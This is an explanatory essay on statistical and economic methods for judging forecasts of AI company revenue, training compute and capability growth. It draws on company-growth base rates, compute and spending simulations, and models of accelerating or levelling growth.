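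In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's growth in each period is random and unrelated to its size or its growth in other periods. If so, the logarithm of its sales follows a random walk, and its log growth over a long period is approximately normally distributed. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (*Nature*, 1996) found that the annual log growth of companies with similar sales follows an exponential form instead of a normal one. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the frequencies fall in a straight line on each side of the peak.

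This shape is the Laplace distribution. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Scaling behavior in economics*, fitted it to the sales of US manufacturing companies from 1974 to 1993:

p(r) = 1/(√2 σ) × exp(−√2 |r − r̄| / σ)

Here r is a company's log growth, r̄ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. The chance of a result more than z standard deviations above the average is ½ exp(−√2 z). A companion paper with the same main title, *Scaling behavior in economics*, found the tent shape for growth over longer periods too, which matters because the tests of OpenAI and Oracle measure growth over five years.

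| Growth per year, companies starting at $2–5 billion | Normal | Laplace | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60% | 0.0003% | 0.04% | about 0.1% |
| 108% or more | about 10⁻²¹ | about 10⁻⁶ | none in 18,897 periods |

At 55–60%, the Laplace distribution gives a probability much closer to the historical record, but still too low. At 108%, its probability is nearly a thousand trillion times the normal distribution's.

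Even the distance of 9.5 standard deviations depends on the scale used to measure growth. Mauboussin and Callahan used percentages, while the research on company growth uses logarithms. If growth multiples are roughly lognormal, converting their mean and standard deviation to logarithms puts OpenAI's projection about 6.8 standard deviations above the average. The Laplace probability then rises to about 3 in 100,000.

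The true tail may be even fatter than the Laplace distribution's. Amaral and colleagues found that extreme results were somewhat more common than it predicts. In *The Growth of Business Firms*, Fu, Pammolli and colleagues examined all US public companies from 1973 to 2004 and found that the tails follow a power law, in which the frequency of a growth rate is inversely proportional to its cube. The chance of exceeding a given rate is then inversely proportional to its square, so a company is about a quarter as likely to exceed twice that rate. Under the Laplace distribution, exceeding 10 standard deviations is more than a thousand times less likely than exceeding 5.

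Fu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme growth to smaller companies with only one or a few products, since one success can transform their sales. Large companies with many products mostly fall in the centre of the distribution. OpenAI is unusual because it has the revenue of a large company but depends on few products. In autumn 2025 ChatGPT subscriptions supplied about 75% of its revenue, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's growth may therefore vary more than that of most companies its size.

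Volatility tends to fall as a company grows. Amaral and colleagues found that the standard deviation of annual growth is proportional to sales raised to the power −0.20, so a company ten times larger has about 37% less volatility. If companies consisted of equal, independent divisions, the power would be −0.5 and the reduction 68%, so the parts of a real company evidently tend to rise and fall together. OpenAI's projection would make it 39 times larger by 2029, and its volatility would roughly halve if this relationship held. A model that kept the volatility of a $3.7 billion company for all five years would overstate the chance of very fast growth in the later years.

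### The probability of something that has never happened

Another way to estimate the probability is to use only the count of cases, without choosing a distribution. A count of zero does not mean the probability is zero, and no new evidence could change an estimate of zero. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two standard ways to get a small positive number instead.

The first is the rule of three. Suppose an event has probability p in each of N independent cases. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no events:

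(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The result is an upper limit with 95% confidence.

The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N cases without the event, the updated average of p is 1/(N + 2). This single estimate is about a third of the upper limit when N is large.

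Both rules depend on what counts as an independent case. The 18,897 periods overlap heavily. A company that stayed in the size range from 2000 to 2010 contributes the periods 2000–2005, 2001–2006 and so on, and each shares four years of growth with the next. The periods come from 2,229 companies, about 8.5 each on average.

| Unit counted | N | Rule of three | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
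| Companies | 2,229 | 0.13% | 0.045% |

Mauboussin and Callahan say that both rules give less than 0.1%. This is true if we count periods, but the rule of three gives slightly more if we count companies. Companies are the safer unit to count, though they are not fully independent either, because a boom or recession affects many at once. A long-lived company can supply more than one useful observation if its periods are far apart.

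A bigger difficulty is that both rules treat OpenAI as a random member of the class. OpenAI's sales were more than tripling in a year, which is not true of most companies with a few billion dollars of sales. A narrower class would contain only companies that had recently grown as fast as OpenAI, and Epoch AI found only four US companies whose sales had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. None reached $100 billion in the next three years, and only Google has reached it since.

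With four cases, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 53% on the probability, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 17%. For a roughly similar goal, growth of 72.7% a year over five years, Laplace's rule gives about 0.03% based on the almost 3,700 periods that began at $10–15 billion. The four cases resemble OpenAI more closely but are too few to rule out much. The larger set gives precise frequencies, but most of its companies had no prospect of growing so fast.

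### Objections to the comparison

The reference class could also depend on industry. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) groups US companies by industry and size, using data from 1984 to 2020. For technology companies with sales of $1–5 billion, five-year growth averaged 6.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 14.1%. OpenAI's projected 108% is 7.2 standard deviations above that average. In healthcare, where the average was 9.3% and the standard deviation 9.8%, it would be 10.1 standard deviations above. The projection is extreme compared with either industry.

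Company size matters more. Among healthcare companies with sales below $1 billion, where a single drug can transform revenue, growth of 108% is only 2.7 standard deviations above average. OpenAI's sales had passed $1 billion in 2023, so comparing it with this group is hard to justify on size, but the comparison may be reasonable because OpenAI depends so heavily on one product.

Base rates can also change over time. The same 2021 paper explains that software and other intangible assets cost little to copy, so a successful company can expand faster than one that has to build factories, and can also decline faster when a better product appears. In 2016, for example, Mauboussin and colleagues found that no company with sales of $100 billion or more had grown at a mid-teens rate for as long as one analyst was predicting for Amazon. By 2021, however, analysts expected Amazon's growth to average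 27.6% a year from 2016 to 2022. Mauboussin and Callahan concluded that base rates are instructive but not decisive, and that forecasters still use them too little.

Inflation is a smaller problem. The tests of OpenAI and Oracle express starting sales in 2024 dollars, and both the forecasts and the historical growth rates include inflation. High inflation in the 1970s raised some of the historical rates, which makes these tests slightly more lenient.

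Economic growth is harder to account for. US output grew by 3.2% a year after inflation from 1950 to 2015, or nearly eightfold. A company with sales of $13 billion in today's money was therefore far larger relative to the economy in 1950 than in 2015, and had less room to grow. A company in 1950 with the same share of the economy as a $13 billion company in 2015 would have had sales of about $1.7 billion, well below the $6.5 billion at which Mauboussin and Callahan ended their wider search. Epoch AI notes that six of its seven companies reached $100 billion within the past fifteen years, and that the milestone gets easier to reach as the economy expands. The lack of precedents from the early decades is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of recent ones.

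The database also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI was one when it made its projections. The effect on the base rates is unclear. Mauboussin and colleagues note that fast-growing companies often list on a stock exchange because they need capital, so public companies may grow faster than companies in general. This argument is weaker when private investors will supply very large sums. Ghaffary reports that in February 2026 OpenAI was close to completing part of a funding round that was likely to raise more than $100 billion. ByteDance, the closest foreign precedent, is also private.

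The main objection in Oracle's case is that the forecast covers one division, which Mauboussin and Callahan note they are comparing with whole companies. A division can grow quickly by drawing on its parent's money and customers, and it usually sells a narrower range of products than a whole company. Past divisions would make a better reference class, but Amaral and colleagues explain that companies have wide discretion in how they report their separate activities, which makes comparisons difficult.

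One solution is to test the whole company. Oracle's total sales were $57.4 billion in the year to May 2025. If the cloud business reached $166 billion and everything else stayed the same size, total sales would grow 30% a year, or about 27% after modest inflation, to about $213 billion in 2030. In *The Base Rate Book*, companies that started with sales above $25 billion grew more than 25% a year in about 0.8% of five-year periods. On this comparison, Oracle's forecast is very ambitious but has precedents.

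### Updating the base rate

Mauboussin and Callahan treat the base rate as a starting point to adjust as evidence arrives. For OpenAI, they give two reasons to raise it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok, 28 months for Instagram and four and a half years for Facebook. OpenAI also expected its 2025 revenue to be about 250% higher than in 2024, well above the 108% growth it needed on average. They also note that many users do not pay and that growth gets harder as a company expands. They do not quantify the adjustment.

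Bayes' theorem shows how large the adjustment would have to be. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the company will meet its projection as if it will not. A starting probability of 0.13%, the rule-of-three limit when counting companies, means odds of about 1 to 742. If fast adoption were 20 times as probable for a company that will succeed as for one that will not, the new odds would be 20 to 742, or a probability of 2.6%. With a starting probability of 0.016%, the same evidence would give only 0.3%. Reaching 50% would require a likelihood ratio of about 742 in the first case and 6,300 in the second.

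The ratio of 20 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. A reliable estimate would require data on how many products spread as fast as ChatGPT and how their makers' revenue then grew. The two pieces of evidence also overlap, because rapid adoption partly explains why revenue grew so fast. Multiplying together a separate ratio for each would count some of the evidence twice.

Mauboussin and colleagues offer another way to combine a company's own record with its reference class:

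estimate = class average + shrinkage factor × (company's result − class average)

The estimate starts from the class average and adds the gap between the company's own result and that average, multiplied by a factor. A factor of 0 gives the class average, and a factor of 1 carries the company's own result forward unchanged. The recommended factor is the correlation between results in one period and the next. For the yearly returns of investment funds, which depend mostly on luck, the factor used is 0.10. If a fund earns 12% and similar funds average 8%, the estimate is 8.4%.

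Running the formula in reverse gives the factor that OpenAI's projection requires. In logarithms, OpenAI's revenue grew by 1.26 in 2025, while the average for companies with sales of $8–12 billion is about 0.055 a year. Reaching $200 billion in 2030 requires growth of 0.547 a year, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.41. This means that about two-fifths of OpenAI's 2025 growth above that average would have to persist, on average, over the next five years.

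Amaral and colleagues cite one study that found that companies growing fast one year tended to grow fast the next, and another that found no such link. The evidence over longer periods is less favourable to OpenAI. *Forecasting Growth*, a chapter in a book on company valuation, reports that high sales growth is usually short-lived and that few companies sustain exceptional growth beyond five years.

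## Judging a forecast by the money and hardware it would need

Company records show how rarely sales have grown as fast as AI companies project, but not whether a particular projection is feasible. Each point on an AI growth curve requires a certain number of chips, the money to buy them, and the buildings and electricity to run them. The third view therefore simulates these inputs and derives the band from them, instead of relying on the output series alone.

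Training compute is the product of spending on hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the training run. In the main projection of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending grows about 3-fold a year, computing power per dollar 1.3-fold and run length 1.13-fold, so training compute grows about 4.4-fold. The natural logarithms of the three factors are 1.10, 0.26 and 0.12, so spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, but a trend line through past training compute does not reflect that limit until growth has already slowed.

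The analyst gets an uncertainty band by repeatedly drawing a value for each input and multiplying the values. The band's width depends on how the inputs are correlated. If good results bring in more money and also speed up chip design, high values tend to occur together, and the band should be wider than independent draws suggest. Epoch AI's model leaves out such links.

### Simulating the end of fast growth

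In 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla at Epoch AI published an early simulation of this kind. In their data, training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly the pace of hardware improvement, and every six months since. The faster pace requires ever larger budgets, so they assumed that growth would eventually slow to the pace of hardware improvement, and the main uncertainty was when this would happen.

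They considered three cases. In the first, weighted 75%, the cost of computing takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and fast growth could last about 8 more years. In the second, weighted 20%, the tenfold fall takes 7 years, with some help from specialised chips, and fast growth could last about 12 more years. In the third, weighted 5%, it takes 4 years, with more help from specialised chips, and fast growth could last about 18 more years.

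For each of 10,000 paths, they drew a reversion date from this mixture and re-estimated both growth rates from a random resample of the data. The growth rate used was

g* = g(fast)^w × g(slow)^(1−w)

where the weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and declines smoothly, faster when the reversion date is near.

The median for the largest training run in 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a band from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. For 2030, the median was 5 × 10^28 FLOP, with a band from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29. The 2030 band extends about 90-fold below the median but only 6-fold above it because, in the model, fast growth can end early but cannot speed up much.

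Compute has since grown faster than the simulation allowed. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the top of the 2025 band and about equal to the bottom of the 2030 band. Even if the 2025 figures refer to the start of the year, interpolating to July raises the top of the band only to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The simulation had no yearly shocks, so its short-range bands left out the chance that one company would train a model far above the trend. Training compute for frontier language models also grew about 5-fold a year, faster than the 4-fold growth that comes from doubling every six months. The assumed return to slower growth had little effect by 2025, so the miss is weak evidence about whether budgets will eventually limit growth. Besiroglu and his co-authors called their results projections of past trends, not predictions.

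### Counting models above a threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, with 90% probability and a median of 165. Their simulation works as follows:

1. Draw the yearly growth of all compute used for AI from a normal distribution centred on 4.1-fold, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
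2. Give a fixed share to training released models: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the largest model's share of that training compute, between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the training compute among model sizes using the pattern of 2017–2023, when each tenfold increase in size brought roughly ten times as much total compute. The exact ratio is random, between about 8 and 12.6.
5. Draw models of each size until the compute runs out, and count those above the threshold.

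They ran this 1,000 times. The largest model's share matters because when the top model is smaller, the same compute is divided among more models. In their example, a share of 5% allows about 56 average-sized models in each size range, and a share of 50% allows about 5.

The model's 90% ranges contained all 24 counts that Kumar and Manning checked for 2020–2023. But Kumar and Manning had fitted the model to data from those same years, and four of the counts were zeros, which the ranges were almost certain to contain.

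The growth rate is a weaker point. Kumar and Manning weighted the historical rate of 6.3-fold at one-quarter and a rate of 3.4-fold at three-quarters. The second rate comes from the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In that forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold, but the world's stock of AI compute grows only 2.25-fold. Applying the 3.4-fold rate to the whole industry probably raises the count, but their database covers only notable models, which lowers it. Raising the weight on the historical rate from 10% to 50% moves the median from 150 to 195.

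Epoch AI's threshold forecast, published a month later, reused the distribution of model sizes from 2010–2024. It varied price-performance, run length and the size distribution at random, and varied investment and the number of models across three scenarios. The scenarios gave 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

Epoch AI then checked how much electricity all those training runs would need. The first version needed too much, so the researchers cut the projected cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the middle scenario and from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the highest. Even after the cut, the highest scenario needed about 700 gigawatts (GW) for training, compared with the roughly 100 GW they expected for all AI. It also needed $13 trillion of hardware, more than a tenth of the world's yearly output. A trend line through model counts would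 not have shown these power and hardware requirements. The researchers called the highest scenario plausible but unlikely.

### Growth takes longer to build as it gets larger

Construction takes time even when money is available. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the wait between planning an AI project and deploying the result. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10–30 billion takes two to three. Investment of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

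Investors want to see returns from one round before paying for a much larger one, so longer waits for returns delay every later round. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment moves the date to around 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase in compute would explain only about two years of this delay. The rest arises because the adjustment lets delays accumulate as compute grows.

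xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although data centres typically take one to two years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. But it also reports that Microsoft cut its yearly plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor memo from Tomales Bay Capital, puts the wait for electrical transformers at more than three years.

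### What slower compute growth would do to capability

A limit on compute can also limit forecasts of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, and that companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. In logarithms:

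growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithms from 1% more experimental compute, once progress has settled into a steady pace. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both terms on the right of the first equation grow in proportion to the total. This gives

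future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

For example, if compute growth slowed from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, its log growth would halve, and a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, reported by The Information in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

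The formula works only if past growth in both series was constant and γ is constant. To check γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with some levelling off at the top. If returns to compute do decline, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

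A more disputed assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to sustain progress without more compute. The forecast is also a single path based on one company's plans, so it has no uncertainty range or p-value. To get those, an analyst would have to simulate many compute paths and apply the formula to each.

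### Checking the AI 2027 compute forecast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked out the hardware this would need. He expected chip efficiency to improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by high-speed memory and the packaging that connects it to processors. Together, these would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. He measured compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

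| Item | Dean's forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | over 15 million |
| Chips, end of 2026 | 40 million | 38–49 million if recent growth continues |
| Spending, 2026 | $600 billion | $720–740 billion planned by four companies |
| Spending, 2027 | $1 trillion | up to $1.16 trillion (a bank's estimate) |
| Power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
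| Largest training run, early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 |

The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, slightly below Dean's figure, but its count covers only five chip designers. Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* at that time that total capacity was doubling every seven months, and by October it estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months. Extending the January total at those two rates gives 38–49 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

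Spending is at least roughly on track. The $720–740 billion is Fitzgerald's total of the four companies' plans for 2026. It includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on warehouses, but leaves out other large buyers. AI servers made up 33–55% of each company's capital spending in 2024, according to Dean's figures, so the total is only roughly comparable with his $600 billion for AI data centres. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

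The power forecast was the least accurate of the three. Tomales Bay Capital gives Epoch AI's January 2026 figure for global AI power capacity as about 30 GW. That is 2 kW for each of 15 million H100-equivalents, while Dean assumed 0.75 kW for 2025. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a site's capacity can exceed what its chips draw. If the gap is real, the 100 million H100-equivalents he forecast for the end of 2027 would need nearly 150 GW, even with the efficiency gains he expected, rather than the 62 GW he allowed.

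The largest training run is also well behind the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own authors, judges compute growth "mostly on pace", except perhaps in the size of the largest run. Their best guess, though they are very uncertain, is that no leading company had trained anything much larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025. The hardware arrived roughly as Dean forecast, but companies seem to have concentrated less of it in single runs than expected.

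Paying for the next increase will be harder. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $496.7 billion, up 93%, while their operating cash flow rose 24% to $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, operating cash flow had exceeded investment by $144 billion. If both kept growing at these rates, investment in the same months of 2027 would exceed operating cash flow by about $340 billion. The companies would have to borrow the difference, sell shares or draw on savings. Shareholders already seem nervous. The companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

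### The size of the world economy

The loosest limit is the world economy, which produces about $120 trillion a year. Suppose frontier AI companies earn $100 billion a year and triple that every year. Revenue reaches $900 billion after two years, $8.1 trillion after four and $73 trillion after six. It equals the world economy after

ln(120,000 ÷ 100) ÷ ln 3 = 7.09 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 6.5 years

where both amounts are in billions of dollars. If the world economy grows 5% a year in the meantime, the answer is nearly seven years. Even if AI made the world economy grow 30% a year, it would be only about eight and a half.

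The limit is approximate. Companies sell to one another, so their total sales can exceed economic output, which counts only the value each company adds. But doubling the limit would postpone the date by less than eight months.

This rules out revenue tripling every year into the mid-2030s if the economy grows at anything like its current rate. It still allows three more years of tripling, which would bring revenue to $2.7 trillion, just over 2% of current world output. Revenue growth must eventually slow, but this does not show when.

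The cost of compute limits revenue forecasts more tightly than OpenAI's revenue history does. That history produced a 95% band for the end of 2028 that reached $8.5 trillion a year. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company spends $100 billion on compute to earn $140 billion. At that ratio, $8.5 trillion of revenue would need about $6 trillion of compute a year, roughly eight times what the four largest builders plan to invest in 2026. The upper part of the band is therefore not credible. OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in revenue would need only about $70 billion of compute, so its hardware needs give little reason to flag it as implausible.

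### Limits that keep rising

Critics of this view can point out that earlier limits were often too low. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* cites a June 2023 forecast of $125 billion in worldwide sales of AI computing chips in 2027. By May 2026, analysts expected Nvidia's data-centre business alone to sell about $73 billion in one quarter, according to Tomales Bay Capital. The four largest builders raised their planned 2026 spending from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in July. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, but these four companies now plan to spend about a tenth of that in 2026.

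Many of these limits were guesses about how much customers and investors would be willing to spend. That willingness can change within months, but a new chip factory still takes years to build. The companies could raise their budgets easily while they had spare cash, but by late 2026 their investment was using almost all the cash from their operations. Their combined plans, which had been rising, fell slightly in October. The past increases in these limits are a good reason to distrust any fixed cap, though they are weaker evidence that the next increase will be as easy.

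An analyst can allow for uncertainty in the limits by drawing them at random, with a spread as wide as past errors in estimating them. Besiroglu and his co-authors did something similar with the date when fast growth would end, but they based the range of dates on scenarios for hardware costs rather than on past errors in estimating limits.

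## Judging a forecast with models in which growth speeds up or levels off

Shortages of money and hardware can slow AI growth, but the pace may also change because of how AI development itself works. A random walk with drift does not allow for such changes, since its average growth rate is the same every year. Some critics of that assumption expect growth to accelerate and others expect it to level off, so they disagree about which forecasts the test gets wrong.

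The argument for acceleration is that AI can speed up its own development. AI systems already write some of the code for new AI systems, and AI companies want them to do more of the research. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, the growth rate will rise as AI improves. A null model with constant growth would then flag forecasts as implausible even though they turn out to be right.

Growth may level off because a new technology often improves quickly at first and then slows, following an S-shaped curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the apparently exponential trend in AI may be several such curves in succession. They say larger models and more data drove progress until about 2023, when companies began training models to reason step by step. If capability is the product of such advances, its log growth is the sum of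 theirs, and stays constant only while new advances replace those that have slowed. A constant-growth null model in effect assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at the past rate, so if they stop, the test will have accepted forecasts that were far too high.

### Three growth curves

Let A be the level of the series, A₀ its starting value and dA/dt its rate of change. The three basic curves are:

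- Exponential: dA/dt = kA, which gives A = A₀e^(kt). The growth rate is always k.
- Hyperbolic: dA/dt = kA^(1+B), with B above zero, which gives A = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/B). The growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at the date t* = 1/(kBA₀^B).
- Logistic: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), which gives A = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)). The growth rate falls towards zero as A approaches the ceiling K. The inflection point, where the yearly increase is largest, comes at half the ceiling.

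The table shows an invented example of each. All three start at 1 and reach 8 in year three. The hyperbola becomes infinite in year ten, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 209 | 64 | 43 |
| 10 | infinite | 1,024 | 93 |

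Over the first three doublings, the hyperbola and the logistic curve both stay within about 8% of the exponential. With a volatility of 0.10, ordinary shocks would hide a difference that small. By year six, the hyperbola is almost five times as high as the logistic curve.

An analyst who assumes constant growth would estimate the same drift from all three curves in year three, because the estimate uses only the first and last values. If the analyst treats that drift as exact and sets the volatility at 0.10, the 95% band for year six runs from 46 to 90. If growth is hyperbolic, the test flags a correct forecast of 209. If growth is logistic, the test passes a forecast of 64, although the series will reach only 43.

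### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration, because research may get harder as the easier ideas run out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a standard model from economics that includes both effects:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become hard to find.

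If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With constant compute, growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. To take invented values, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%, but if β is 0.9, each doubling lowers it by 7%. A modest change in one uncertain number can therefore decide whether growth speeds up or slows down.

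Ord thinks models of this kind make infinite growth look too easy. They leave out what he calls the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to an improved successor. If each round takes at least a fixed amount of time, A cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvements are.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Under the equation dA/dt = A ln A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth can't continue indefinitely because it would become infinite at a finite date, but that alone doesn't rule out other kinds of accelerating growth.

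### Roodman's model of the world economy

World population provides the longest record of accelerating growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve projected an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Von Foerster's curve had no random shocks, so it could not show how large a departure from the trend would be surprising. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, built a model that could. He applied it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out some technical detail, the model is

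growth rate = sy^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for steady gains or losses that do not depend on output. Roodman's accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the feedback part of the growth rate by nearly half.

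Roodman tested the model with hindcasts. For each observation, he fitted the model to the earlier data alone, simulated many paths to that date, and found the percentile at which actual output fell. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although by then the data used to fit the model included the earlier acceleration. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100, with no link between one and the next. Instead, the high values cluster in the industrial revolution, and the four since 1990 are all low.

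In another of Roodman's charts, every simulated path starts in 10,000 BCE, and actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This makes the model look better, but he fitted that version to the whole history, including the outcomes it appears to predict.

Projected forward from 2019, the model makes it practically certain that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, so 19 more years of data postponed it by 16 years. He does not expect output to become infinite. He points out that the model omits the time people need to adopt innovations and the limited supply of energy, and he takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable.

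The infinity also makes the model less useful as a null model. Once more than 2.5% of simulated paths have become infinite, a two-sided 95% band has no upper bound, and the test cannot reject any forecast as too high. An analyst would have to add limits on money, hardware or energy to the model before using it to test an ambitious forecast.

The model's simplicity causes other problems. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that Roodman's model ignores the tendency of periods of acceleration and stagnation to persist. On that view, the slow growth of recent decades should delay any growth explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter adds that population growth may have driven much of the past acceleration and is unlikely to do so again.

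The period studied also affects the choice of model. Growth has clearly accelerated over the past 12,000 years, but US output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. An analyst with only the US record would have little reason to choose an accelerating model.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Another approach is to look for changes in the economy that should accompany an acceleration. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used this approach to test the idea that computing and AI will cause economic growth to speed up sharply. He set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year.

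In Nordhaus's analysis, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. If it replaces them easily, companies use more and more of the input that is improving fastest, and overall growth speeds up. If it does not, the slowly improving inputs limit overall growth, however cheap computing becomes. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that in one of his simulations, growth accelerates although technology improves at a constant 10% a year. The acceleration comes entirely from capital's growing share of income.

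Nordhaus checked seven signs using US data that ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No shift of the required kind | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
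| Capital goods get cheaper faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | It fell slightly | Negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Its share rose, led by software and research | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

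Even the two positive results suggest a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information technology would take more than a century to reach a comparable level.

Unlike fitting a curve to output, these tests can show whether the supposed cause of acceleration is present. But the dates come from extending short trends in a straight line, which is doubtful for a process that is supposed to accelerate. The data also end before the current AI boom. The results are good evidence that a takeoff was not under way by the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2020s.

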